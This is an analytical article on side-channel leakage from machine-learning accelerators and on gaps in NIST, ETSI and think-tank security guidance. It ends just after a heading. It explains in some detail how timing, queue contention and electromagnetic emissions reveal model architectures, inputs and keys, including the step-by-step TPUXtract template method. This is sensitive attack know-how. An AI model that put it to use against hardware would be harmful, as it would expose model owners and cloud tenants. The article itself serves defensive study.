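# Side-Channel Leakage from Machine-Learning Accelerators and the Limits of Cloud-Security Guidance

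## How a chip's behaviour reveals the work it does

A side channel is a signal that a computation gives off unintentionally and that lets an observer infer something secret. Examples are the time a calculation takes, the electric power it draws, the electromagnetic emissions from its circuits, and the delays it causes to other programs on the same machine. The field developed around encryption devices, and the *Side-Channel Attack* glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still covers only leakage from a cryptosystem. Over the past decade or so, researchers have applied the same methods to chips that run neural networks, where the secret is a trained model or the data fed into it.

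An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that speeds up the arithmetic of neural networks. The term covers graphics processors (GPUs), which also do other work, and custom accelerators built only for this arithmetic. Custom accelerators include Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which run in data centres, and the smaller Neural Engine in Apple's phones and computers. Cloud providers rent out accelerators. A tenant is a customer whose workload runs on a provider's hardware, and co-tenants are tenants who share some of that hardware.

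A program can detect when another program is using the same chip by timing its own work. In *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) describes a program that repeatedly sent the same tiny matrix multiplication to the engine on an Apple chip and timed each call. When the program ran alone, its median wait was 153 microseconds. When a second program kept the engine busy, the median rose to about 355, because the engine takes one job at a time and the first program's calls had to queue. The first program had no access to the second one's data, but its own delays revealed when the second was running. They revealed little about how much work the second program was doing, since the delay rose only from 333 to 395 microseconds as that work grew roughly 64-fold.

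A cooperating sender and receiver can also use the same queue to communicate deliberately, which is called a covert channel. In NIST's *covert timing channel* entry, the sender varies its own use of a shared resource so that a second party sees response times change. Bryngelson switched the busy program on and off in a random 16-bit pattern, at 2.5 bits per second, and recovered 14 of the bits from the delays. Bryngelson also gives a practical rate of 20 to 50 bits per second, based on the shortest pulses the measuring program could detect.

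Side channels differ from two other hardware weaknesses that surveys tend to cover alongside them. The first is leftover data, which memory chips keep for a while after the power goes off. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) describes attackers who read this data by restarting a machine abnormally or moving the memory to another one. Clearing the memory prevents this but does not stop a side channel, because the observer never reads the memory. The second is the fault attack, which changes data. In Rowhammer, the best-known case, a program accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. *GPUHammer* (2025) applied this to NVIDIA GPU memory and cut the accuracy of models by up to 80%, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) covers two later attacks that use such flips to take over the host computer.

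Papers define "side-channel attack" differently. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) counts fault injection as an "active" side-channel attack, while *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) limits the term to passive observation. The narrower usage is more helpful because a defence that stops bits from flipping doesn't prevent passive observation.

### How an accelerator runs a layer

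A neural network is a series of layers, and most of the work in a typical layer is matrix multiplication, which multiplies a table of input numbers by a table of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The weights and the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers and how they connect) make up the model. In a large model, the matrices are far too big for the chip's multipliers to process at once, so a compiler, the program that translates the model into instructions for the chip, cuts them into tiles and sets the order in which the chip processes them.

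On a TPU, the weights start in off-chip memory, a fast stack beside the processor. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* explains that the chip copies pieces of the weight and input matrices into a much smaller on-chip memory, then loads a block of 128 by 128 weights into an array of multipliers. Each cell of the array holds one weight, multiplies it by an incoming number, adds the product to a running sum and passes the sum to the next cell. Engineers call this array systolic because data moves through it in regular beats. The results return to off-chip memory through the on-chip memory, and while the array works on one piece, the chip is already fetching the next.

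Someone outside the computation can measure an effect of nearly every one of these steps. The multiplications take time, draw power and cause emissions. The power and emissions vary with the number of circuits that switch and, more faintly, with the values in them. Transfers occupy memory, caches and links that other programs may be waiting for. Many chips also have performance counters, which are registers that tally this activity for use in tuning software. Bryngelson found 24 in the Neural Engine, for things such as stalled cycles, bytes moved and energy.

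An observer can infer parts of a neural network's structure from memory addresses without seeing the stored values. Lee and colleagues explain that one layer writes its output to memory and the next layer reads it back. A read from a recently written address therefore marks the boundary between two layers, and the amount of data gives the size of that output. Regions that the chip only reads are likely to hold weights.

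### A worked example

Duration is the easiest of these signals to reason about. The following simplified case assumes that the tiles run strictly one after another and that the array never waits for memory.

An accelerator with a 128 by 128 array of multipliers splits a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix into 32 × 32 = 1,024 tiles, each 128 by 128. If a tile takes about 512 cycles (ticks of the chip's clock) to process 256 rows of input, the layer takes 1,024 × 512 = 524,288 cycles. Widening the layer from 4,096 outputs to 5,120 raises the number of tiles to 40 × 32 = 1,280 and the time to 655,360 cycles. On a chip that runs at a billion cycles per second, the difference is 0.13 milliseconds, and an observer who can measure it can infer that the layer grew by a quarter.

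The figure of 512 depends on what the chip can do at the same time. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE-Sim v3*, a simulator of such arrays, use the formula

2R + C + T − 2

for the cycles per tile, where R and C are the rows and columns of the array and T is, in this arrangement, the number of input rows. Here it gives 638: 128 cycles to load the weights, 256 for the input rows to enter, and 254 for the last of them to cross the array. A chip that loads the next weights during the current tile saves the first 128 and needs 510, or about 512. Google's first TPU did better still. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, describe tiles that follow each other through the array without a gap, so that a tile costs only as many cycles as it has input rows.

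| How the tiles run | Cycles per tile | Layer with 4,096 outputs | Layer with 5,120 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loading counted | 638 | 653,312 | 816,640 |
| Weight loading hidden | about 512 | 524,288 | 655,360 |
| Tiles fully overlapped | 256 | 262,144 | 327,680 |

The wider layer takes 1.25 times as long as the narrow one in every row of the table, but the absolute times are less helpful. A narrow layer on a chip that loads its weights separately takes 653,312 cycles, almost the same as the 655,360 cycles for a wide layer on a chip that hides the loading. An observer therefore has to know how the chip behaves, and usually learns this by practising on an identical device. Horváth and colleagues list access to such a device among the standard assumptions of physical attacks.

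Even with that knowledge, time gives only a range of sizes. Any width from 4,993 to 5,120 spans 40 tiles and takes equally long, because a partly empty tile takes as long to process as a full one. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* shows this on a real GPU, where the duration stays constant as long as the number of tiles does. The total time also doesn't reveal which side of the matrix grew. And with fully overlapped tiles, 320 input rows through the narrow layer take exactly as long as 256 through the wide one. An observer can resolve some of these ambiguities with ordinary knowledge of the field, since the output width of one layer is normally the input width of the next, and designers like round numbers.

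On an array like this, the duration reveals none of the example layer's 16.8 million weights, because multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. But on hardware that skips zeros to save time, the values do affect the duration. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a timing attack that uses this shortcut to predict a network's classifications.

A chip running a large language model often spends more time fetching weights than multiplying them. *How To Scale Your Model* gives the example of a model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, on 32 TPUs. Each chip has to read 12.5 gigabytes for every step of output, which takes about 10 milliseconds however fast the multipliers are. Someone who knows the type and number of chips and sees a step finish in 10 milliseconds can therefore calculate an upper limit on the total size of the weights read in that step.

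### Why encryption leaves this unchanged

Encryption in transit protects messages between the customer's computer and the provider's, and encryption at rest protects files on a disk. Neither protects the computation itself, because the chip needs the actual numbers, so the provider decrypts the model and the request before the chip works on them. However strongly the stored model file was encrypted, the layer in the example still consists of 1,024 tiles and takes just as long to run. Access controls have a similar gap, because they decide who may open a file or log in to a machine, and Bryngelson's measuring program did neither to its neighbour.

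Encrypting the memory attached to the chip reduces the leakage but does not eliminate it. The contents become unreadable, but the chip still has to request them by address, and Mohammadi and colleagues cite work that reconstructed encrypted models from the pattern of those requests. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted numbers, would keep unencrypted values off the chip, but the number of operations would still grow with the size of the layer.

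Changing the signal requires changing the computation or its surroundings. For the Neural Engine, Bryngelson lists batching, coarse time slices and padding to a constant rate. All three have to be done in software above the queue because the engine has no isolation setting for individual calls. These measures reduce speed or capacity, whereas encrypting a connection hardly affects either.

### Who can observe, and what they can learn

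A remote client is the weakest observer, able to send requests and time the answers like any user of a language-model service. In *Latency Prediction for LLM Inference on NPU Systems*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied NPUs (neural processing units, another name for custom accelerators) that need a separately compiled program for every input length. Operators therefore compile programs for a few lengths and pad each request up to the next one. On a recent TPU, one extra token, or word fragment, beyond 4,096 raised the time to the first word of the answer from 71 to 171 milliseconds. A client that times its own requests learns about the system, since it already knows what it sent, but someone who can time another person's requests learns roughly how long their text was. Network delays and queues would blur this jump on a public service, though a 100-millisecond difference would be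 hard to hide.

A co-tenant shares hardware with the victim and can infer the victim's activity from its own delays when the two compete for a queue, a cache, memory or a link. On an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the customer can rewire, it can also measure power. Lee and colleagues describe co-tenants who build a power sensor right next to the victim's design.

The operator runs the machines and can read their power meters, counters and memory traffic at any time. In most clouds it has little need to, because, as Lee and colleagues point out, an operator with full control of the host computer can take the data on its way to the accelerator. Side channels are useful to the operator only when some other protection blocks this direct access.

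An attacker who holds an antenna over the chip or connects a meter to its power line gets the most detailed signal. Horváth and colleagues imagine a hospital employee who attaches a probe to a portable ultrasound machine to steal the model inside. Data centres are harder to enter, and where the memory sits in the same package as the processor, there is no exposed connection between them to tap. However, some processors report their power use through a software interface, and an attacker who can read it gets a less detailed version of the probe's signal remotely.

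An observer may want a model's architecture, its weights, or its inputs and outputs. The architecture is the easiest to get, because a few numbers describe each layer and the signals change visibly at layer boundaries. Horváth and colleagues found that every published method for extracting weights through physical side channels either recovers the architecture first or assumes that the attacker already has it.

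Weights are harder to recover. An attacker who wants an encryption key needs only 128 or 256 bits, but a model has millions or billions of weights, and Horváth and colleagues show in simulations that errors in one layer spread to the next and spoil the recovery there. The difficulty of recovering inputs falls somewhere in between. Attackers have recovered the silhouettes of simple pictures from the power a chip draws during the first layer, but Lee and colleagues note that this works mainly for plain shapes on plain backgrounds. An attacker may need only the category that the network assigned to an input, which is the diagnosis if the network sorts medical scans.

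### How custom accelerators differ from CPUs and GPUs

An ordinary processor (CPU) keeps recently used data in caches, guesses which way a program will branch and reorders instructions. These features make its timing depend on the data in many small ways, and attackers have exploited a good number of them. Jouppi and colleagues left these features out of the first TPU to make response times predictable, and control logic takes up 2% of the chip. Custom accelerators generally follow a schedule that the compiler fixes in advance.

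Lee and colleagues argue that this regularity makes attacks harder, because the timing of individual operations no longer varies with the data and only coarse patterns remain, such as the total cycles for a layer. Thousands of multipliers working at once also blend their power draw into a single trace, or series of measurements, in which no one multiplication stands out. Both points hold for weights and inputs, but the regularity probably helps an attacker recover the architecture, because the same layer takes the same time on every run and a few repetitions average out the noise.

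Makers publish little about how their chips work inside. Park and colleagues compared the published details of three generations of TPU and one Amazon chip with those a detailed simulation would need. Google and Amazon disclose the size of the multiplier array for all four chips, but not the timing of the off-chip memory or the workings of the interconnect for any of them. A simulation of the Amazon chip that used estimates for the missing details was off by as much as 323% for some simple operations. However, somebody who can time a chip from outside does not seem to need these details. Park and colleagues then treated the chips as black boxes, measured total response time twice for each compiled length, and predicted the response time of other requests with a mean error of 2.15%. They did this to plan capacity, not to attack a system, and inferring an unknown model from response times is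 harder than predicting the response times of a known one.

Power management also produces a signal. The Neural Engine switches off completely between jobs, and the first job after a pause of about 100 milliseconds takes roughly half a millisecond longer while the power comes back. In principle, a program could time its own first call to tell whether someone else had just been using the engine. Bryngelson reports the delay but no test of this idea.

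Defenders have few tools. Apple offers no documented way to confirm that a computation ran on the Neural Engine, and its operating system withholds the values of the 24 detailed counters from ordinary programs. Neither a snooping neighbour nor an owner trying to detect the snooping can therefore read those values, but totals for the whole engine, such as energy used and bytes read from memory, remain readable.

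Like custom accelerators, GPUs split work into tiles, run thousands of multipliers in parallel and move large amounts of data to and from off-chip memory. Their running time also rises in steps as a matrix grows. NVIDIA gives the example of a GPU with 108 processing units and a multiplication that splits into exactly 108 tiles. Widening the matrix from 1,536 columns to 1,544 produces 117 tiles, so the last nine have to wait for a second round and the duration roughly doubles.

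Other findings about custom accelerators do not carry over to GPUs. A GPU has caches, and it runs every kind of operation on the same general-purpose units, largely one after another. Custom accelerators have separate engines for matrix multiplication and for simpler steps, and Park and colleagues found that a simple step following a multiplication is almost entirely hidden by it. On a GPU the step is not hidden in this way, so an observer might see individual operations that would be invisible on a TPU. GPUs also have far more public documentation, and their software libraries choose among several tile sizes for a given matrix, which weakens the link between matrix size and running time.

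So a leak on one kind of chip is a reason to test another kind, not proof that the other kind leaks too. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures (2025)*, a survey, found that most power-based studies of neural networks used CPUs and FPGAs, and that GPUs, small TPUs and other custom accelerators had received too little attention given how widely they are used. A lack of published attacks on a particular data-centre chip is therefore weak evidence that the chip is safe.

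## What NIST and other guidance asks for, and where it stops

NIST's guidance on AI data centres names side-channel attacks as a threat but contains no remedy specific to them. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares these centres with the high-performance computing (HPC) systems that scientists use for large simulations, then lists threats and possible solutions. NIST published it as draft SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. On 24 August, NIST's web page for the draft listed no other version.

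The draft is voluntary for private operators. Guo and Tomlinson intend it as groundwork for later guidelines, and they note that AI data centres still lack established standards of their own. Omissions are easy to fix at this stage, but they could also carry over into those later guidelines. The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, the site perimeter and the power and cooling equipment to a separate effort, although these largely determine whether someone can get close enough to a chip to measure its emissions.

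### Where side channels appear in the draft

Guo and Tomlinson list a wide range of accelerators: GPUs, Google's TPUs, NPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and language processing units (LPUs), which run trained models at high speed. They note that these chips have different design goals and use different technologies, but they don't address those differences in their list of threats, although chips with caches can leak in different ways from chips with fixed schedules.

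Guo and Tomlinson discuss side-channel attacks in two passages about shared hardware. One covers virtual environments, where software pools physical machines, including GPUs and TPUs, for users to draw on as needed. They warn that side-channel attacks and flaws in the hypervisor (the software that keeps virtual machines apart) could compromise the integrity of the AI workflow. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the computation. An attacker who only observes a side channel alters neither, so the more direct danger is to confidentiality, which the warning leaves out.

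The other passage concerns centres with several tenants, where an operator may rent out fractions of an accelerator. It lists side-channel attacks alongside data leakage between tenants, malicious power or heat attacks, and "noisy-neighbor" contention, in which one tenant slows another down. The list separates contention from side channels, but they can be the same phenomenon. On Apple's Neural Engine, the slowdown in one program reveals the other. An operator who treats contention only as a loss of speed could accept a delay that hardly affects performance but still leaks information to another tenant.

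The term also appears in connection with baseboard management controllers, small processors that let administrators monitor and restart servers remotely. Guo and Tomlinson cite earlier work in which login credentials, rather than models, leaked from these controllers through side channels. The controllers also record temperature, power draw and fan speed, so an attacker who takes one over can monitor the server's power use. Readings for a whole server are probably too coarse to distinguish the layers of a neural network, though they would show when a large job starts and stops.

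Guo and Tomlinson's section on accelerator vulnerability does not mention side channels. It gives two examples, uncleared video memory and Rowhammer-style attacks on GPUs, which are both real problems but not side channels.

Theft through a model's normal interface gets much more space. Guo and Tomlinson define four attacks that work through prompts, including distillation, in which an attacker trains a cheaper copy on a model's answers. They don't explain how an attacker could learn a model's architecture by timing the chip.

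### What the proposed solutions would do

The draft groups its solutions under six headings, none of which mentions side channels. Some of the measures could still incidentally help against them. The table covers a co-tenant who runs small jobs on a shared accelerator and times them, as Bryngelson's measuring program does.

| Solution in the draft | What it involves | Likely effect on the timing co-tenant |
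|---|---|---|
| Protecting the access zone | A gateway that screens and logs requests to models | None, since the co-tenant sends the victim's model no requests |
| Monitoring and logging | A search for unusual patterns of use and access | Could expose a stream of identical tiny jobs, if somebody looks for one |
| Zero trust and hardware-based trust | Checks on every user and device, verified start-up, confidential computing | Little, since the co-tenant has valid credentials and reads no memory |
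| Human oversight | Approval before critical actions, such as releasing a model | None |
| Fault-tolerant workflow | Backup copies and recovery after failures | None |
| Security and verification by design | Tests and compliance checks from the start of development | Depends on whether anyone tests for leakage |

Confidential computing comes closest to a remedy. It runs a workload inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), whose memory the operating system and the operator are not meant to read. Guo and Tomlinson recommend it because it keeps data encrypted and isolated while in use, even from the data centre's staff. It blocks direct reading of the data, but the running time of a protected job can still be measured.

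Guo and Tomlinson mention another relevant measure outside their list of solutions. They describe "performance isolation" between tenants as a factor in choosing data-centre network technology. A network that guarantees each tenant a steady speed would also hide much of one tenant's traffic from another. The draft does not make this connection or extend the idea to accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson do say that their list is not comprehensive, so the gap does not necessarily mean they consider side channels unimportant.

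### The older catalogue of controls

Much cloud-security guidance is based on an older NIST publication, SP 800-53. It catalogues controls, which are individual safeguards that an operator can adopt and an auditor can check. Three controls are relevant to side channels: SC-4 covers information that passes between users through shared system resources, SC-31 covers the analysis of covert channels, and PE-19 covers electromagnetic emanations.

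Covert-channel analysis would suit shared accelerators. An operator could measure how fast two cooperating programs can communicate through an accelerator's queue. If they can communicate at all, a victim's activity may also be detectable there, because the same delays carry both signals. The measured speed would usually overstate the leak, since a victim isn't deliberately sending information.

A control protects a system only if the operator selects it, so NIST offers baselines and overlays. Baselines are ready-made selections of controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact, and overlays adapt a baseline to a particular kind of system. In May 2026, Guo, Licata and colleagues published SP 800-234, an overlay for HPC. It starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls to HPC with extra guidance or discussion. An operator worried about side channels can add SC-4, SC-31 and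 PE-19 to whatever baseline or overlay it uses.

The overlay will probably influence the rules for AI, because Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on it when they develop guidelines for AI data centres. Its writers come mainly from national laboratories, defence and space agencies, and universities, institutions that usually know who their users are. A commercial cloud may place two competitors on the same machine, so guidance that works for a laboratory will need additions there.

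The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, maintains its own lists of controls, including an AI Controls Matrix. Its *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* call for audit policies that cover the infrastructure that runs models, how it scales and how resources are managed. An auditor could examine accelerator sharing under such a policy, but the wording is so general that this depends on the auditor knowing to ask about it.

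### Confidential computing in NIST's cloud guidance

Confidential computing gets a good deal of official attention. NIST's agenda for a workshop on AI data-centre security lists four talks on architecture and workloads, two of them on confidential computation or TEEs (NIST, 2026). *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a separate NIST draft from May 2026 (IR 8320E), shows how a customer can run an encrypted model on a cloud provider's machine (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026).

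Their method makes the release of a decryption key depend on evidence about the machine:

1. The customer's program, running in a protected virtual machine, asks the hardware for a signed report on its state. This evidence is called attestation.
2. An outside service checks the report and returns a signed token.
3. The program sends the token to a key broker, which compares it with the model owner's policy.
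4. If the values match, the broker obtains the decryption key and encrypts it so that only this program can open it.
5. The program recovers the key, decrypts the model inside the protected area and runs it.

Bartock and colleagues do not use the term "side channel" in their draft, and they neither include side channels in its scope nor exclude them. They claim only that the key stays hidden "under normal operation" and that the protection holds on a platform with current patches and a verified configuration. A careful reader may take these limits as allowing for side channels, but an operator cannot tell from the draft whether the protection covers leakage through timing or power.

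The worked example doesn't help much either. It uses an Intel processor in Microsoft's cloud, with no accelerator, and a small model that estimates a patient's diabetes risk from eight values such as age and blood glucose. A model that small does very little arithmetic, and there is no neighbouring accelerator job to observe. The example shows how the key is released but doesn't test what information would leak while a large model runs.

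Bartock and colleagues say their example policy releases the key only to a machine whose trusted components are up to date, but the policy they print sets the option that enforces this to "false". Manufacturers often fix hardware leaks by updating these components, so a customer who relies on attestation would want to switch the check on before copying the policy.

### Europe's requirements for shared accelerators

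ETSI, a European standards organisation, goes further than NIST on sharing. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) applies to AI platforms in data centres and in smaller installations near the user. ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a systematic security baseline for the platforms on which models train and run. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

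ETSI requires a platform to provide a service that isolates the tenants of a shared GPU or NPU. Tenants must not be able to access one another's shares or exceed their own quotas. ETSI also recommends hardware isolation, which it explains as giving each tenant its own computing and memory resources instead of letting tenants take turns.

ETSI's recommendation to separate tenants' computing units and memory space would remove the queueing signal that Bryngelson measured on the Neural Engine, because tenants with separate computing units do not wait for each other. But these tenants may still compete for a cache, memory bandwidth or a link, and they may draw on the same power supply. Hardware isolation of this kind therefore reduces the leakage, by an amount that can be determined only by measuring a given chip.

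ETSI also recommends making it difficult for a tenant to "infer the existence of any other tenant", which is stricter than anything in the NIST drafts. Bryngelson's timings show that the Neural Engine would fail this test. If a data-centre accelerator fully met the recommendation, a co-tenant could not tell when a victim was active, let alone what it was running. However, the recommendation appears in the clause on protecting models and data in transmission and storage, next to rules about each tenant's encryption keys, so an assessor could easily check the keys without ever measuring the chip's timing.

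The specification also encourages operators to collect the kind of data that side-channel attackers want. For reliability, ETSI recommends monitoring an accelerator's temperature and power in real time, and an annex recommends interfaces that let applications retrieve the hardware's current state and statistics. The general access rules apply to these readings, but the specification doesn't specifically advise showing tenants only their own share or making the readings coarser, which would be an easy way to reduce leakage.

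The ETSI specification lists "energy and latency attacks" among the attacks that a service for screening requests should detect. The phrase usually refers to inputs that make a model waste power or time, not to side-channel attacks, in which an observer measures the model's power use or timing.

TS 104 033's omission of side channels originates in a 2023 ETSI report, whose threat analysis it adopts unchanged. The report lists 16 threats to the platform and 21 to the models, data and scripts on it, none of which is a side channel. The closest is a user who starts from a legitimate virtual machine, container or device and attacks other users' resources. The suggested defences include closing unnecessary interfaces, fixing known flaws and giving each process minimal permissions, but a program that only times its own jobs can comply with all of these.

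The two entries on the theft of a model's structure and weights both assume that the thief gains access to the storage or memory that holds the model. Neither covers an observer who infers the structure from timing without that access. ETSI stresses that its tables are not exhaustive, and a later edition could add an entry for this attack.

### The case that the gap is real

Two American think tanks argue that existing standards leave the hardware in AI data centres exposed to side-channel measurement. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53, the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices and ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of centres that train the most advanced models. It concludes that these standards were not designed for AI training, and that standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on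 emanations outside classified environments.

FAI also points to a lack of places to inspect traffic. In an ordinary company network, data entering or leaving passes through a few points where a firewall can examine it. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators over dedicated links, at volumes that ordinary inspection tools may be unable to handle, and some of the points where those tools would sit do not exist. This matters most for detecting bulk theft or sabotage. Better inspection would help only indirectly with side channels, because it would not stop a chip from leaking information but might help a defender notice a program that is measuring the chip.

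The analysis covers data centres with one owner and one tenant. Its argument about emanations therefore applies to spies and insiders near the hardware, and provides little support for claims about co-tenants in a public cloud. Operators of shared clouds face different observers, who rely more on queues and caches than on antennas.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) puts side channels first in its list of neglected attack techniques. In IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and input from 21 experts, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich judge that today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against them. They add that secret chip designs make it hard for outside researchers to check these defences. This is an expert judgement made without measurements of particular chips, but it agrees with the research record, in which data-centre accelerators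 have received little testing.

IAPS wants governments to fund research on hardening AI chips, and suggests a dedicated programme manager for AI hardware security at DARPA, the US defence research agency. One of its reasons is that responsibility for some weaknesses is spread across several companies. With side channels, for example, the chip maker decides which parts tenants share, the cloud provider decides who shares them, and the customer decides how its model runs, so each can reasonably expect one of the others to deal with the leak. Another reason is that building protection into a data centre at the outset costs less than adding it later.

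### The reply that existing controls can do the job

A sceptic can accept these observations and still see no need for new standards, and FAI supports much of that argument. It does not call the existing standards wrong or insufficient, and it describes many of their controls as directly applicable. In the near term, it recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and writing an overlay specifying where accelerators need different or additional measures. IAPS wants a new standard but largely agrees with FAI on the first step, since it would begin with current best practice and add protection against states in later phases.

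An overlay could address much of the risk from co-tenants. It could forbid other tenants from sharing an accelerator that is running sensitive work, restrict access to power readings and performance counters, and require a covert-channel analysis before an operator rents out fractions of a chip. Operators could adopt all of these measures without waiting for new hardware, though they would lose some capacity.

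A tailored overlay can require that a chip's emissions reveal nothing about a model, but an operator cannot comply if no maker sells such a chip and there is no agreed test for it. In those cases, the research that IAPS proposes has to come before the requirement. The dispute is therefore partly about which kind of leak people mean. Rules about sharing can deal with much of the leakage between tenants, but power and electromagnetic leakage requires either shielding and guarded rooms or changes to the hardware.

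Secure facilities can also reduce the number of observers, though they don't change the signal. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the US research organisation RAND, describes centres that would run models and that operators could build now with proven technology. Their connectivity is limited, their software is fixed and physical access is restricted, so an outsider would have few opportunities to run a measuring program or place a probe. These restrictions also make the design unsuitable for most commercial services, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

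### What deserves the money first

The strongest objection to spending on side-channel defenses is that thieves have easier ways to steal a model. FAI points out that checkpoints, the backups operators save during training, are portable copies of the model, and that existing standards do not protect them well enough. Someone who copies a checkpoint gets the exact weights, whereas a probe yields at best an error-prone reconstruction.

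IAPS lists covert channels among the possible ways to move stolen weights out of a data centre. At 50 bits per second, the upper end of Bryngelson's practical estimate for the Neural Engine, moving one terabyte would take about 5,000 years. Channels on other hardware may be far faster, but even one a million times faster would need nearly two days. The thief would also need a program that already had access to the weights.

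RAND (2024) set out an influential way to rank such risks. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, estimated how feasible each method of theft was for each class, and described five security levels for AI companies. They concentrated on weights, partly because weights are easier to secure than a model's architecture. An architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know, and an engineer can memorize it.

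This weakens the case for spending heavily on defences against timing attacks that reveal the architecture, the kind of leak that researchers have demonstrated best. If a company's staff already know the architecture, a rival may be able to learn it by hiring one of them, and it could get out in many other ways.

The argument is less convincing for encryption keys. An encrypted model's weights are only as safe as the key, and the same 50-bit-per-second channel could carry a 256-bit key in about five seconds. In the scheme that Bartock and colleagues describe, the key is present inside the protected area so that the program can decrypt the model. An attacker who has a copy of the encrypted file and learns the key through a side channel can decrypt the model without measuring any weights. IAPS uses encryption keys as its example of what side-channel attackers look for.

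It is also less convincing for a customer's inputs. RAND studies only the theft of weights, and FAI analyses only single-tenant training centres, so neither says much about a hospital or law firm that sends confidential material to a model in a shared cloud. Engineers do not memorize those requests, and a stolen checkpoint does not contain future ones. For such a customer, a co-tenant who can infer the length or category of an input may be a more immediate concern than the theft of the model.

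Priorities also change as defences improve. An operator who leaves checkpoints open to dozens of employees should fix that before buying shielding. Once a provider has secured its files and management systems and moved its work into TEEs, the remaining attackers have more reason to measure the hardware. Changes to a chip can take years to reach customers, so research will come too late if it starts only after the easier routes are closed. It would be reasonable to spend most of today's operating budget on access controls, checkpoints and management networks, while also paying for independent leakage tests and research on the next generation of accelerators.

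## Google's Edge TPU read by its electromagnetic emissions

Google's Edge TPU is a small custom accelerator for cameras, phones and other devices that run trained models locally instead of sending data to a data centre. Google publishes neither the chip's internal design nor its clock speed. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) at North Carolina State University nonetheless recovered the architectures of 18 neural networks from the chip's electromagnetic emissions, 14 of them without error. Their attack, published in December 2024, reveals the type, size and settings of each layer, but not the weights.

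### The observer's position and equipment

The attacker in this study has physical access to the device. Kurian and colleagues removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, Google's development board for the Edge TPU, and placed an electromagnetic probe just above the chip. They assumed the attacker can feed the victim model random inputs of the right size and load other models onto the same board. The attacker must know which software the device uses, here Google's TensorFlow Lite, but need not know anything about the model, its training data or its outputs.

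A motorised table moved the probe across a 10 by 10 grid to find the best spot while the chip ran a small network. A strong signal at 500 megahertz suggested the chip's clock speed. That speed fits Google's claim of 4 trillion operations per second. If the chip has 64 × 64 multipliers, as earlier researchers assumed, and each performs a multiplication and an addition per cycle, 500 million cycles a second give 4.1 trillion operations a second. The probe then stayed over the grid square where the 500-megahertz signal was strongest.

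Recordings can be compared only if they start at the same point in the computation. The researchers programmed one of the board's pins to signal the start of each computation, and a pattern detector then searched the emissions for a characteristic shape and triggered the oscilloscope. An attacker might not be able to use the pin on a locked commercial product. A typical layer lasted about 5 to 8 microseconds, or 6,000 to 10,000 samples at 1.25 billion samples per second.

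### Recovering one layer at a time

The test models process images, and many of their layers are convolutions. A convolution slides small grids of weights (filters) over the image. Its settings include the number and size of the filters, the stride (how far a filter moves at each step), the padding at the edge of the image and the activation function, a simple operation on each result. Kurian and colleagues drew up a list of candidates for every layer:

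| Layer type | Settings tried | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 numbers of filters, 6 filter sizes, 2 strides, 2 paddings, 2 activation functions | 432 |
| Depthwise convolution (one filter per channel) | 6 filter sizes, 2 strides, 2 paddings, 2 activation functions | 48 |
| Pooling (shrinks the image) | 6 window sizes, 2 strides, 2 paddings, 2 types | 48 |
| Fully connected | 1,000 numbers of nodes, 5 activation functions | 5,000 |

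That makes 5,528 candidates per layer. An attacker can't tell them apart in isolation, because a layer's trace also depends on the layers before it. Kurian and colleagues compared two networks that had the same pooling layer as their second layer. The first layer had 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other, so the pooling layer processed four times as much data in the larger network, and its trace looked quite different.

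Many earlier attacks trained a classifier in advance on recordings of known models, and failed on any model outside that set. A classifier that covered every case would have to distinguish about 31 million combinations for two layers and roughly 10^105 for 28. Kurian and colleagues avoid this by building their reference recordings, or templates, during the attack:

1. They record the victim model and discard the opening stretch, in which the chip's software converts the input to 8-bit numbers. The first layer starts where the signal first reaches 80% of its maximum.
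2. They run each of the 5,528 candidate first layers on the same chip and record one trace of each.
3. They slide every template along the victim's trace and calculate the correlation at each position. The best match gives both the settings of the layer and the point where it begins.
4. They fix that layer, put every candidate second layer behind it, and repeat the comparison.
5. They stop when no more than 5,000 samples remain after the last recovered layer.

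For MobileNet V1, a small image classifier with 28 layers, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with eight 3 by 3 filters and a stride of 2. The best match for the second layer was a depthwise convolution that began 72 samples after the first layer ended. Recovering each layer takes about three hours, nearly all spent making templates, so this model would take three and a half days. The largest test model has 242 layers and would take a month. An attacker could save time by trying common layer sequences first.

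In 17 of the 18 models, some layers add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. These layers are recognisable in the trace, and one of their inputs always comes from the layer just before, but the trace doesn't show where the other comes from. For additions, Kurian and colleagues identified the source by setting the weights of each possible source to zero in turn and checking whether the addition's signal weakened. This requires a way to alter the victim model, which they did not demonstrate, and it doesn't work for joins.

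### What the 99.91% counts

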